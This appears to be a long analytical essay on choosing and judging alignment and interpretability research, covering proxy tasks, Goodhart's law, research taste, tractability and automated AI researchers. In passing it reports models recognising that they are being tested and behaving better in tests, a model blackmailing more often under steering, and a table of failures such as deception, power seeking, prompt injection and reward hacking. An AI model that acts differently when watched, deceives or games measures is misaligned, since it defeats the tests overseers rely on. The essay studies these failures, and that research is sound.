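The case is weaker evidence against SAEs than Google DeepMind's team implies. The team stresses that SAEs did not beat steering vectors made from a single pair of prompts. But Anthropic had already used an SAE to compare Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier version from its training, and found that features for fake and fictional content had grown stronger. That was one of the two findings that made test awareness the investigation's main subject, which fits the team's own view that SAEs are good for discovering things. An SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was also one of the two patterns that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in Anthropic's longer simulated conversations.

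Anthropic later stopped relying on some of its tests. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its suite of blackmail, murder and fraud scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The suite contained many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so. A perfect score would no longer have persuaded Anthropic that the model was safe, so by the team's test, Anthropic needed a new proxy.

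### How much validity is worth

Researchers can try many methods on a fast proxy task, and they choose better among those methods when the task is valid. The following calculation, original to this report, uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between speed and validity.

Suppose a researcher has n methods to choose from. Each has a true quality and a score on the proxy task. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The researcher tests all the methods and keeps the one with the highest score. A method with a score of p has an expected true quality of r × p, so the method that the researcher keeps has an expected true quality of

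r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from the standard normal distribution. This is about 0.85 for three draws and 2.51 for 100.

If the correlation r between a proxy's scores and true quality is 0.3, the top scorer of 100 methods has an expected quality of 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.9, the top scorer of only three methods has an expected quality of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.76. In this example, the weak proxy has to be more than 30 times faster than the strong one to do as well. If the strong test takes a month, the weak one can take about a day at most.

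| Methods tried | Weak proxy (r = 0.3) | Strong proxy (r = 0.9) | Strong proxy with a flaw that 1% of methods exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 0.00 |

Validity matters so much because expected quality is proportional to the correlation r but grows very slowly with n, the number of methods tried. Doubling r doubles the expected quality. A researcher who had already tried 100 methods would need to try about two million to get the same gain.

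The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, that they all take the same effort to test, and that the correlation is the same for the best methods as for ordinary ones. Assuming independence overstates the value of the fast proxy, because 100 variations on one idea are worth fewer than 100 separate attempts. The calculation also assumes that the researcher learns nothing from the methods that fail, which understates the value of fast feedback, since studying failures can lead to better methods.

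In the columns with a fixed correlation, trying more methods always helps. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise for it. The last column shows a simple version of this. Suppose one method in 100 exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the top score, though its true quality is average. If the researcher tries 100 methods, there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits the flaw, in which case the researcher will pick it. The expected quality of the chosen method peaks at a little over 20 methods, then falls as the researcher tries more, although the top score keeps rising.

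A flaw in a stand-in task does more harm when people try to exploit it or when training selects for exploiting it. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will score well on alignment tests, so a developer who chooses training methods by those scores may unintentionally select for test recognition.

### Goodhart's law in practice

The team acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss any strategic deception. The team advises researchers to challenge their own proxies regularly by asking how success on the task could differ from what they care about, what they would miss by looking only at this measure, and what happens on different data. It also advises them to adjust or replace a proxy that stops tracking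 the North Star.

Critics objected in 2026 that this advice doesn't explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. This is hard to answer, because nobody would need a proxy if they could measure progress on the North Star directly. At best, researchers can compare one proxy with another. They might hold out a second test while developing methods, and suspect the first if its scores rise while the second's stay flat. Anthropic did something a little like this when it used several test sets and found that the effect of steering depended heavily on the scenarios.

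In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to useful decisions outside interpretability. They want methods to beat alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, to work across different models and inputs, and to change the target behaviour without harming other abilities. These checks would catch a method that had overfitted to one setting, but not a flaw that all current tests share. One such flaw may be that models recognise artificial scenarios.

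A second objection is that the programme asks interpretability researchers to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then makes their methods compete with easier ones that skip that work. If only methods that win on a measurable task survive, the field may stop learning how models work. This is another version of Goodhart's law, with task performance as the proxy for understanding. The team replies that proxy tasks can measure understanding directly, as the planted-goal experiment does. It also cares less about whether the work counts as interpretability than about whether it helps AGI go well. This second reply will convince people who share that priority, but not those who expect deep understanding to matter most in the end. Orgad and colleagues take a middle position, in which exploratory work remains necessary but the field also tracks what that work makes possible.

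Commenters under the team's post raised a third concern, about which models to use. One argued that specially constructed models will often be better proxies than today's ordinary models, because future systems will differ in ways that researchers can predict. For example, prefilling works well now partly because current models don't check for it, but a smarter model might. Researchers could test this by teaching a model about prefilling and seeing whether the technique still works. Someone replying from the team's side accepted constructed models for testing one specific, expected behaviour, but doubted that exploring them freely would reveal much about real systems. They preferred to use a real model whenever one shows the behaviour, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

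Another commenter suggested that researchers should be free to work without a proxy task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. The team's side agreed but called this a high bar. When the best available proxies are very poor, the team usually advises waiting until more capable models make better ones possible. Richard Ngo objects more fundamentally that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries.

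### Using the task only at the end

Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, doesn't work quite as the team recommends. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His group starts from an interesting question or behaviour and tries many things until it understands what is happening. According to the team, the test-awareness work began when the group wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. With this steering, the model blackmailed people more often.

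The rise in blackmail was a sign that the researchers had found something, but it would have been a bad target. If they had searched for whichever steering produced the most blackmail, they might have just made the model worse and learned nothing about test awareness. The team reports Lindsey's view that researchers should optimise only for suppressing the awareness, not for the misbehaviour rate. This partly guards against Goodhart's law, because a measure is more trustworthy when nobody has optimised for it. Anthropic's 8% figure doesn't fully meet that standard, because it comes from the most effective of 14 patterns, and Anthropic tuned the strength of the steering to make the effects as large as possible without seriously damaging the model.

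Lindsey's group has also worked for longer than two weeks without a task. One project, led by Christina Lu, started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of exploring, the group noticed that the direction along which the model's activity varied most seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. The group then had an objective task, which was to test whether holding this direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. The team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the group had looked for proxy tasks from the start. A strict two-week limit, even extended once, might have ended it, although the team would let researchers continue if they saw signs of progress.

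Both of the team's main cases support using proxy tasks to check research more than to guide it. In the SAE work, the team learned from proxy tasks that a technique it had already developed was less useful than it had hoped. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, the researchers were following their curiosity. The clearest example of a task guiding research is Casademunt and Juang's project, though the team calls its account of that project stylised.

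The team attributes the success of Lindsey's group to two advantages that most readers lack. Its members are among the first to study new frontier models and can see private training data, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. They also have great research taste, meaning a good sense of which leads to follow. As a compromise, the team often recommends that people early in their careers choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to keep it.

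## Training newcomers and forming judgement

People early in their careers usually lack the research taste that Google DeepMind's team admires in Lindsey's group. The third argument for fast feedback is that it helps them acquire this taste, along with more basic skills. A beginner improves by trying something and finding out what was wrong with it. If skill grows with the number of informative corrections, beginners should start on problems where corrections come often. Getting a useful result every working day gives a beginner about 80 chances to improve in four months, compared with one if the first result arrives at the end.

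This comparison holds only if the corrections are about the skill being learned. Eighty corrections to a person's code will teach them to program, but may teach them nothing about which programs are worth writing. The argument is therefore much stronger for learning to run experiments than for learning to choose problems, and the people who give the advice mostly accept this.

### Starting with the quick skills

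Neel Nanda considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments are quick and need modest computing power. He advises newcomers to learn research skills roughly in order of how soon they can tell whether they did well. They can judge an attempt to write, run or debug an experiment within minutes or hours. It takes weeks to see whether they set the right priorities or abandoned a direction at the right time, and months to see whether a research idea was good.

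The first stage lasts a month at most. Learners cover the basics broadly, including linear algebra and the main techniques, and write a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch. Nanda warns against spending months on papers before writing any code, since people find out which gaps in their knowledge matter by working on a project.

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each. Learners don't need their own good ideas yet, and Nanda suggests they "cheat" by picking something well defined, such as an extension of a published paper. They practise exploring without a plan, which is fine as long as they are learning something, and doubting their results, especially exciting ones. In the third stage they work in one- to two-week sprints and review each one afterwards. They switch projects unless the sprint went very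 well, and the best sprints grow into full projects.

A learner finishes between two and 20 attempts in the second stage. Nanda bases the programme on his experience as a mentor, not on a comparison with people who learned another way, and he calls his advice highly opinionated.

He also says that the programme's early stages won't produce good judgement about problems. He defines taste broadly, as the judgement behind every research decision that has no obvious right answer, including which odd result to pursue and which experiment will be convincing. He compares it to a neural network that starts out badly tuned and needs a lot of training data. Beginners get plenty of this data from running experiments but very little from choosing projects. He therefore tells them to expect their judgement about projects to develop slowly, and to rely on mentors or established research directions until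 it does.

### A few tests a year

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. Olah suggests exercises that are much quicker than a real test, though less accurate. In one, the learner lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In another, the learner watches for other people trying ideas the learner also had, and compares the results with what the learner expected. Someone who brainstorms regularly may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's projects can provide far more feedback than their own.

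A calculation with invented numbers shows how slow the real tests are and how much the quick ones could help. Suppose a researcher picks projects that succeed 60% of the time, when picking at random would give 50%. By the usual statistical standards it would take about 190 projects to detect the difference, or nearly 50 years at four projects a year. Now suppose a mentor, asked whether an idea is good, gives the right answer with probability q. Each of the mentor's verdicts is then worth about

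(2q − 1)²

of a real test. A mentor who is right 70% of the time gives verdicts worth 0.16 each, so about six of them carry as much information as one finished project. If the mentor rates 60 ideas in an afternoon, the learner gains the equivalent of ten projects, or two and a half years of work. With a mentor who is right 60% of the time, the same afternoon is worth about two projects.

The calculation treats each project as a success or failure, but researchers can learn more than that from a real project. Nanda recommends writing down predictions beforehand and working out afterwards whether luck, execution or judgement explains the result. The calculation also assumes that the mentor's mistakes are random. If the mentor consistently underrates some kind of idea, more ratings will make the learner more confident in the same mistake.

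Some researchers think this happens often. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas other people called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed seldom give such advice. Sergey Gorbunov went further and told junior researchers not to listen to established ones, though he noted that this advice could be used to reject the advice itself.

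Newcomers who learn from other people's published projects see too few failures, because researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked. They may conclude that nearly all of those researchers' ideas were good.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Psychologists have studied when practice leads to good judgement and when it leads only to confidence. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what people can observe and what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

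Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how, and a few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of those in adults. Stock picking fails the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it, so experience can't produce skill even when feedback is fast.

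A cue can be valid without guaranteeing the outcome. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though many good bets lose. Choosing research problems could be similar, but a poker player can play thousands of hands in a few months, while a researcher gets a few projects a year.

They also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Nanda similarly warns newcomers that people generally become convinced of their research ideas well before their intuitions are any good.

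Fast feedback can also be wrong, as in Hogarth's wicked domains. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) sharpen his distinction between kind and wicked by separating the setting where people learn from the target setting, where they apply what they learned. A learning environment is kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they don't. In a summary, Brooker (2019) lists some possible mismatches: people may learn from only part of the target setting, from more than it contains, or from cases that only partly overlap with it.

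Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease, so the quick feedback he got always confirmed his hunches. A milder form of this could occur in research if senior researchers give their favourite ideas the best students and the most computing power. Those ideas would tend to succeed, and nobody would learn how well the neglected ones would have done.

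Applied to research, the two conditions separate the skills quite sharply. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Skill | Usual wait for feedback | Valid cues? | What practice is likely to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiments | Minutes to hours | Yes | Reliable intuition |
| Designing an experiment that separates two explanations | Hours to days | Mostly | Reliable intuition for familiar kinds of model |
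| Deciding when to abandon a project | Weeks | Partly | Slow learning, with a bias: people rarely see what an abandoned project would have found |
| Choosing a problem | Months | Unclear | Weak intuition, unless a mentor or other people's results add to it |
| Judging what will help with future AI systems | Years, if ever | Unknown | Confidence, with no guarantee of skill |

The last row is the worrying one for alignment. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, citing Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasting, in which highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Predicting which present research will matter for much more capable AI may be easier, because some technical facts about neural networks will probably carry over. But a researcher's years of experience are not in themselves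 evidence of skill at this kind of prediction.

For decisions like these, Kahneman and Klein both like the premortem, which doesn't require waiting for a result. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down the reasons. People can generate more criticisms when someone tells them that the failure is certain. A team choosing a year-long project can do this in an afternoon, although it can only bring out doubts that someone on the team can think of.

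### Do experienced researchers agree?

Learning from a mentor works best if good researchers broadly agree about which ideas are good. Otherwise, a newcomer who learns to predict one mentor has learned only that mentor's opinions. Baig, Joren and Benton measured this agreement in *TASTE* (2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, to test whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research.

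The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows, who spend four months on an empirical safety project. It had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have motivated these proposals and then write 135 new ones, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four researchers scoring each set of three. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong, which took about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

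The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined the first pair's discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
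| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. The paper's main result is that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly.

The rise to 68% among strongly confident judgements rests on about 60 comparisons. Even if those were independent, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 80%, so chance could easily explain the rise from 59%. The 68% is also the best of six combinations of confidence and stage, and one researcher, who agreed with the others 62% of the time, supplied more than half of the judgements behind it. However, Baig and colleagues found that averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave no improvement, at 57%, so if the rise is real, it probably came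 from the reasons people exchanged.

The recorded conversations suggest why talking would help only sometimes. Anthropic's Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix either. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Further talk seldom settles that question, though an experiment might. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. In one exchange, one researcher defended a simple experiment as the natural first step, and the other disliked it because it wasn't novel. Both explained their reasons, and neither changed their order of preference.

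For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. It also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one had turned up in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. On the 85 pairs where the other researchers had a preference, they agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time, which the team treats as the accuracy of a human expert. The figure ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped. Because the team selected these pairs for being clear, the 77% is a poor guide to the much larger number of proposals on which researchers split evenly.

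Of the 19 AI models the team tested, Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With that many models, one score of 60% would be unsurprising even if all of them were guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is better evidence that it has some skill.

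The team gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, hoping the models would pick up the judgement behind them. This improved some models' accuracy but not others', and their explanations often relied on crude rules about individual people. One model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marked down projects that use a lot of synthetic data, then used that description to guess the next score. A student who practises predicting a supervisor's answers could easily learn similar rules. Nanda's version of the exercise partly guards against this, because he wants learners to predict the mentor's reasons as well as the verdict, then restate the reasons in their own words until the mentor accepts the summary.

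### Agreement and correctness

Nobody carried out the proposals in the benchmark, so *TASTE* measures whether researchers agree, not whether they are right. Ten people who share a blind spot could agree on every pair of proposals, and someone who disagreed with all of them could be a better judge.

Kahneman and Klein faced the same difficulty in defining an expert. Researchers who study skilled professionals at work usually rely on the judgement of peers, but they also want evidence that the consensus has an objective basis. Firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under another commander have seen how far many fires spread. Olah estimates that researchers get a few tests a year, so a safety researcher with four years of experience has seen the outcome of perhaps a dozen of their own project choices, and one with six months may have seen one or none.

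The obvious check is to run the projects. With two people working for four months on each, all 50 proposals would take about 33 person-years, and a random sample of ten would take under seven. The results would show which projects produced interesting findings, but learning which ones helped make a powerful AI system safer would take much longer.

Low agreement among experienced researchers limits what newcomers can learn from any one of them, though high agreement would not prove that taste is real. If two experienced researchers agree only about half the time on ordinary proposals, then at least one of them must often be wrong, or they want different things. A learner does better to collect opinions from several mentors, and to give more weight to a mentor who is strongly confident and has already discussed the idea with someone who disagreed. This advice is based on the pattern in the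 benchmark and is just as uncertain.

### Do short projects teach a taste for short projects?

Critics who accept everything in Nanda's programme can still worry about how it shapes newcomers' judgement. Someone who spends their first year on problems that give answers within a week may come to feel that a good problem is one that gives quick answers. This worry is separate from John Wentworth's complaint about whom the field recruits, because it would apply even to someone who arrived with no preference for such problems.

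Psychology offers a plausible mechanism for the objection. Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", which means being skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence. Such professionals get ample feedback on short-term tasks, which supports their confidence, while feedback on their long-term judgements is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. A researcher trained on week-long projects is in a similar position. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, such a person learns from one part of the target setting and applies the lesson to all of it.

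Nanda's programme is a partial answer because its final stage leads to full projects. But learners in that stage drop a project after one or two weeks unless it is going very well, so they seldom see how one that started slowly would have turned out. A beginner who followed this rule strictly would have abandoned a project like Christina Lu's work on the Assistant character and concluded that such projects don't work.

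*TASTE* contains a little evidence against the idea that short fellowships teach researchers to favour the easiest projects. Many of the human researchers in the study came through or worked around such fellowships, including MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The team asked five models to compare pairs of proposals by importance, novelty and how likely two competent people were to finish the project in the time allowed. The human researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models thought harder to finish. Their preferences correlated with the models' judgements of feasibility at −0.29 to −0.42 in the paper's chart, although its text gives roughly −0.2. They also preferred the proposals that the models thought more novel, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.51.

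This counts against only the crude form of the objection. The models rated difficulty, and one human researcher supplied about 40% of the answers in the benchmark. More importantly, every proposal described an empirical project for two people over roughly four months, and the researchers were told to imagine choosing projects for fellows, so none of them could prefer a three-year theoretical project. A student or an AI system that learned taste from these judgements would learn which four-month projects appeal to people who do that kind of work.

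A proper test would take people of similar ability, some trained on short projects and some on long ones, and compare how they choose among problems of every length. Counting how many from each group get jobs or publish papers wouldn't settle the question, because employers and reviewers may share the preference that the objection is about.

Newcomers can get some experience of slow problems without spending years on each one. Olah suggests helping with someone else's project to see a new area closely without a long commitment. He also includes a warning from Andy Matuschak, who said he tended to rush to carry out an idea as soon as it seemed tractable, though waiting often led him to a deeper version. Boaz Barak recommends looking for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if solving it wouldn't sound impressive.

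Studying slow research that has already finished may be the fastest way to practise judging slow research. Olah recommends reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. A reader can stop before the outcome, guess which side was right, and read on to check, getting feedback in minutes on a question that took 20 years to settle. The cases need careful choosing, because histories mostly record the ignored ideas that turned out to be right. A reader who studies only those will learn to expect that neglected ideas usually deserve more attention.

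## Feedback speed in estimates of tractability

Part of research taste is weighing how much a problem matters against the chance of progress on it, and Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often do this differently. People in the effective altruism movement, who look for ways to do the most good per unit of effort, use a framework that makes the weighing explicit. It rates a problem by its importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability, in the sense defined earlier, and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). The product of the three is the value of one more researcher:

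good done / extra researcher = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort / extra researcher)

The fractions on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their shared terms cancel. A tractability of 0.5 means that 1% more effort solves another 0.5% of the problem. If N equally productive people already work on the problem, one more person raises the effort by a fraction 1/N, so neglectedness is 1/N.

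The following example uses invented numbers to compare a fast problem that many people work on with a slow one that few do.

| | Fast problem | Slow problem |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 200 | 10 |
| Extra effort from one more researcher | 0.5% | 10% |
| Tractability | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of the problem that one more researcher solves | 0.25% | 0.5% |

The fast problem is ten times as tractable, but a newcomer solves twice as large a share of the slow one, so the newcomer should choose the fast problem only if solving it is worth more than twice as much. If it is worth three times as much, the newcomer's work is worth 0.75 on the fast problem and 0.5 on the slow one. If the slow problem is instead worth five times as much as the fast one, the newcomer's work on it is worth ten times as much.

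The slow problem's advantage shrinks as more people work on it. Once it has 20 people, one more solves 0.25% of it, the same share that one more person solves of the fast problem. If tractability stays constant as the teams grow, the best split assigns people to each problem in proportion to its importance times its tractability. If the two problems are equally important, about 19 of these 210 researchers should work on the slow one. If the slow one is five times as important, 70 should, which still leaves most of them on the fast problem.

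### Progress that outsiders can see

Fast feedback can raise estimates of a problem's tractability in two ways. It lets researchers try more ideas and drop the wrong ones sooner, so the same effort solves more of the problem, which is a real increase in tractability. It also gives funders, supervisors and newcomers results they can look at, which raises their estimates without solving any more of the problem. One way to separate these effects is to imagine that the researchers got their results just as quickly but nobody outside the team could see them. Only the progress they would still make counts as tractability.

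The confusion arises because people seldom measure tractability directly. They judge it by the progress they see from recent effort, and progress is easier to see on some problems than on others. Suppose two problems both have a tractability of 0.2, but outsiders notice all the progress on one and only a quarter of the progress on the other. They will estimate 0.2 and 0.05, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from visibility. If the slow problem in the table had been underrated in this way, one more researcher would solve 2% of it instead of 0.5%.

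A lack of results is weaker evidence that a problem is intractable when feedback is slow. Suppose that half of all problems are tractable, and that a tractable problem shows visible progress within a year 90% of the time if feedback is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. Suppose also that intractable problems never show any. After a year without progress, the chance that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 9% if feedback is fast, but only to 44% if it is slow. People who treat the two cases alike will give up on slow problems too early. Supporters of a slow problem could also make the opposite mistake and persist too long, since they can work for years without learning much about whether it is tractable.

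Visible progress can also overstate tractability when it is measured with a poor proxy. In early 2024, for example, the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders would have led to a high estimate, although they proved a poor guide to usefulness. An estimate based on a proxy should be lowered according to how poorly the proxy measures the actual goal.

Visible progress is useful because it lets people find out with little effort whether a problem is tractable and leave if it isn't. That justifies trying a problem with fast feedback for three months, but gives little reason to think that three years on it would achieve more than three years on a slower one. Fast feedback can also lower a problem's score, because quick results attract people, and each additional person reduces how much the next one adds.

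### Starting from what looks quick

Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has recommended choosing projects by what he calls forward-chaining, which means building on what looks quick and promising today. The alternative, back-chaining, starts from the final goal and works out which steps would lead to it. John Wentworth objected that forward-chaining from quick and easy projects, while paying attention to whatever other people are discussing, will reliably produce publications and conversation but have almost no counterfactual impact. He argued that someone else would probably have done something similar, and that the result is unlikely to change how anyone thinks about or builds AI.

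The framework already covers part of this objection, because neglectedness divides by the number of people working on the problem, which allows for the fact that others would have made some of the same progress. Applying a further discount to every project on a crowded problem because "someone would have done it anyway" counts the other researchers twice. But a further discount is fair for a project that is more obvious than most on that problem, as a project chosen for being quick and widely discussed is likely to be.

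Perez replied that some existing research agendas are at least somewhat promising and get too little work. A researcher who executes quickly and well can, for instance, double the amount of good work on one of them. He accepted that his method is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more attention than they deserve. He said he also uses back-chaining himself, for example in his work on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to hide harmful behaviour. He thought the disagreement was partly about whether alignment lacks ideas or lacks people to carry them out.

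Perez's reply depends more on neglectedness than on speed, because one person can't double the work on an agenda that already has 200 people. Suppose four of the 200 researchers on the fast problem work on one agenda within it. With the same tractability of 0.5, a fifth person solves 12.5% of that agenda. If the agenda makes up 2% of the whole problem, that is 0.25% of the problem, the same as an average newcomer would contribute. The agenda is a better choice than average only if its share of the problem is larger than its share of the people. Perez has to identify such agendas, and Wentworth doubts that looking for quick projects is a good way to find them.

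### How existing knowledge sets the cost

The framework takes tractability as given, but a question may be hard only because nobody has answered the questions around it. The economists Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, model this by placing all possible questions on a line. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and the answer drifts at random along the line, as a diffusing particle does over time. Anyone who knows one answer can therefore guess the answers near it, with less certainty further away. For a question at distance d beyond the last known answer, the guess has a variance of d. For a question between two known answers that are X apart, at distance d from one of them, the variance is

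d(X − d) / X

A researcher chooses a question and how much effort to spend on it. A vaguer initial guess leaves a wider range of possible answers to search, so the same effort is less likely to succeed. The range is twice as wide for a question four times as far beyond the known answers.

Distance also affects what an answer is worth. In the model, people use a guess to make decisions only if it is precise enough, and a guess becomes worthless when its variance reaches some limit. Taking that limit as 1 and starting from a single known answer, the formula gives these values for a second discovery:

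| Distance from the known answer | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| Very far | close to 1 |

A discovery close to existing knowledge adds little because people could already guess the answer well. One very far away improves guesses only about questions near it, so an intermediate distance gives the most immediate value. A researcher who must also spend effort on the search will choose a question closer to existing knowledge than that. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that researchers left to themselves choose questions that are too narrow and fail too often.

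The model also supports pursuing what Carnehl and Schneider call moonshots, questions too distant to be worth answering for their own sake. Once someone answers a moonshot, later researchers can work in the gap between that answer and the old ones. The variance at the midpoint of a gap of width X falls from X/2 to X/4, so those researchers succeed more often and choose more valuable questions. A funder should encourage moonshots if it is patient and research takes neither very little nor very much effort.

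An estimate of a slow alignment problem's current tractability leaves out how solving it would affect the tractability of related problems. For example, a good definition of an agent that accepts correction (problem C) might turn several vague questions about training such agents into ones that researchers could test. The framework can include this effect, but only if someone counts it as part of the problem's importance.

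The model assumes that researchers recognise the right answer when they find it, which is an important limit for alignment. Under this assumption, a search may fail, but nobody adds a wrong answer to the stock of knowledge. In problem B, where an AI model may have falsified the evidence, researchers could wrongly believe they had succeeded, and a distant answer that was wrong would mislead everyone who tried to fill the gap.

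### Research by AI agents

The effort in these calculations has so far come from people, but AI agents can now supply much of it on problems where a program can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine parallel agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score runs from 0, for a model no better than its weak teacher, to 1, for a model as good as one trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues argue that people should hand well-specified problems over to agents, because time spent on them is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more.

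Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that already have public benchmarks:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
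| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
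| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score from a separate program. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

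For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained model in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

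For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the failures. The participants had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

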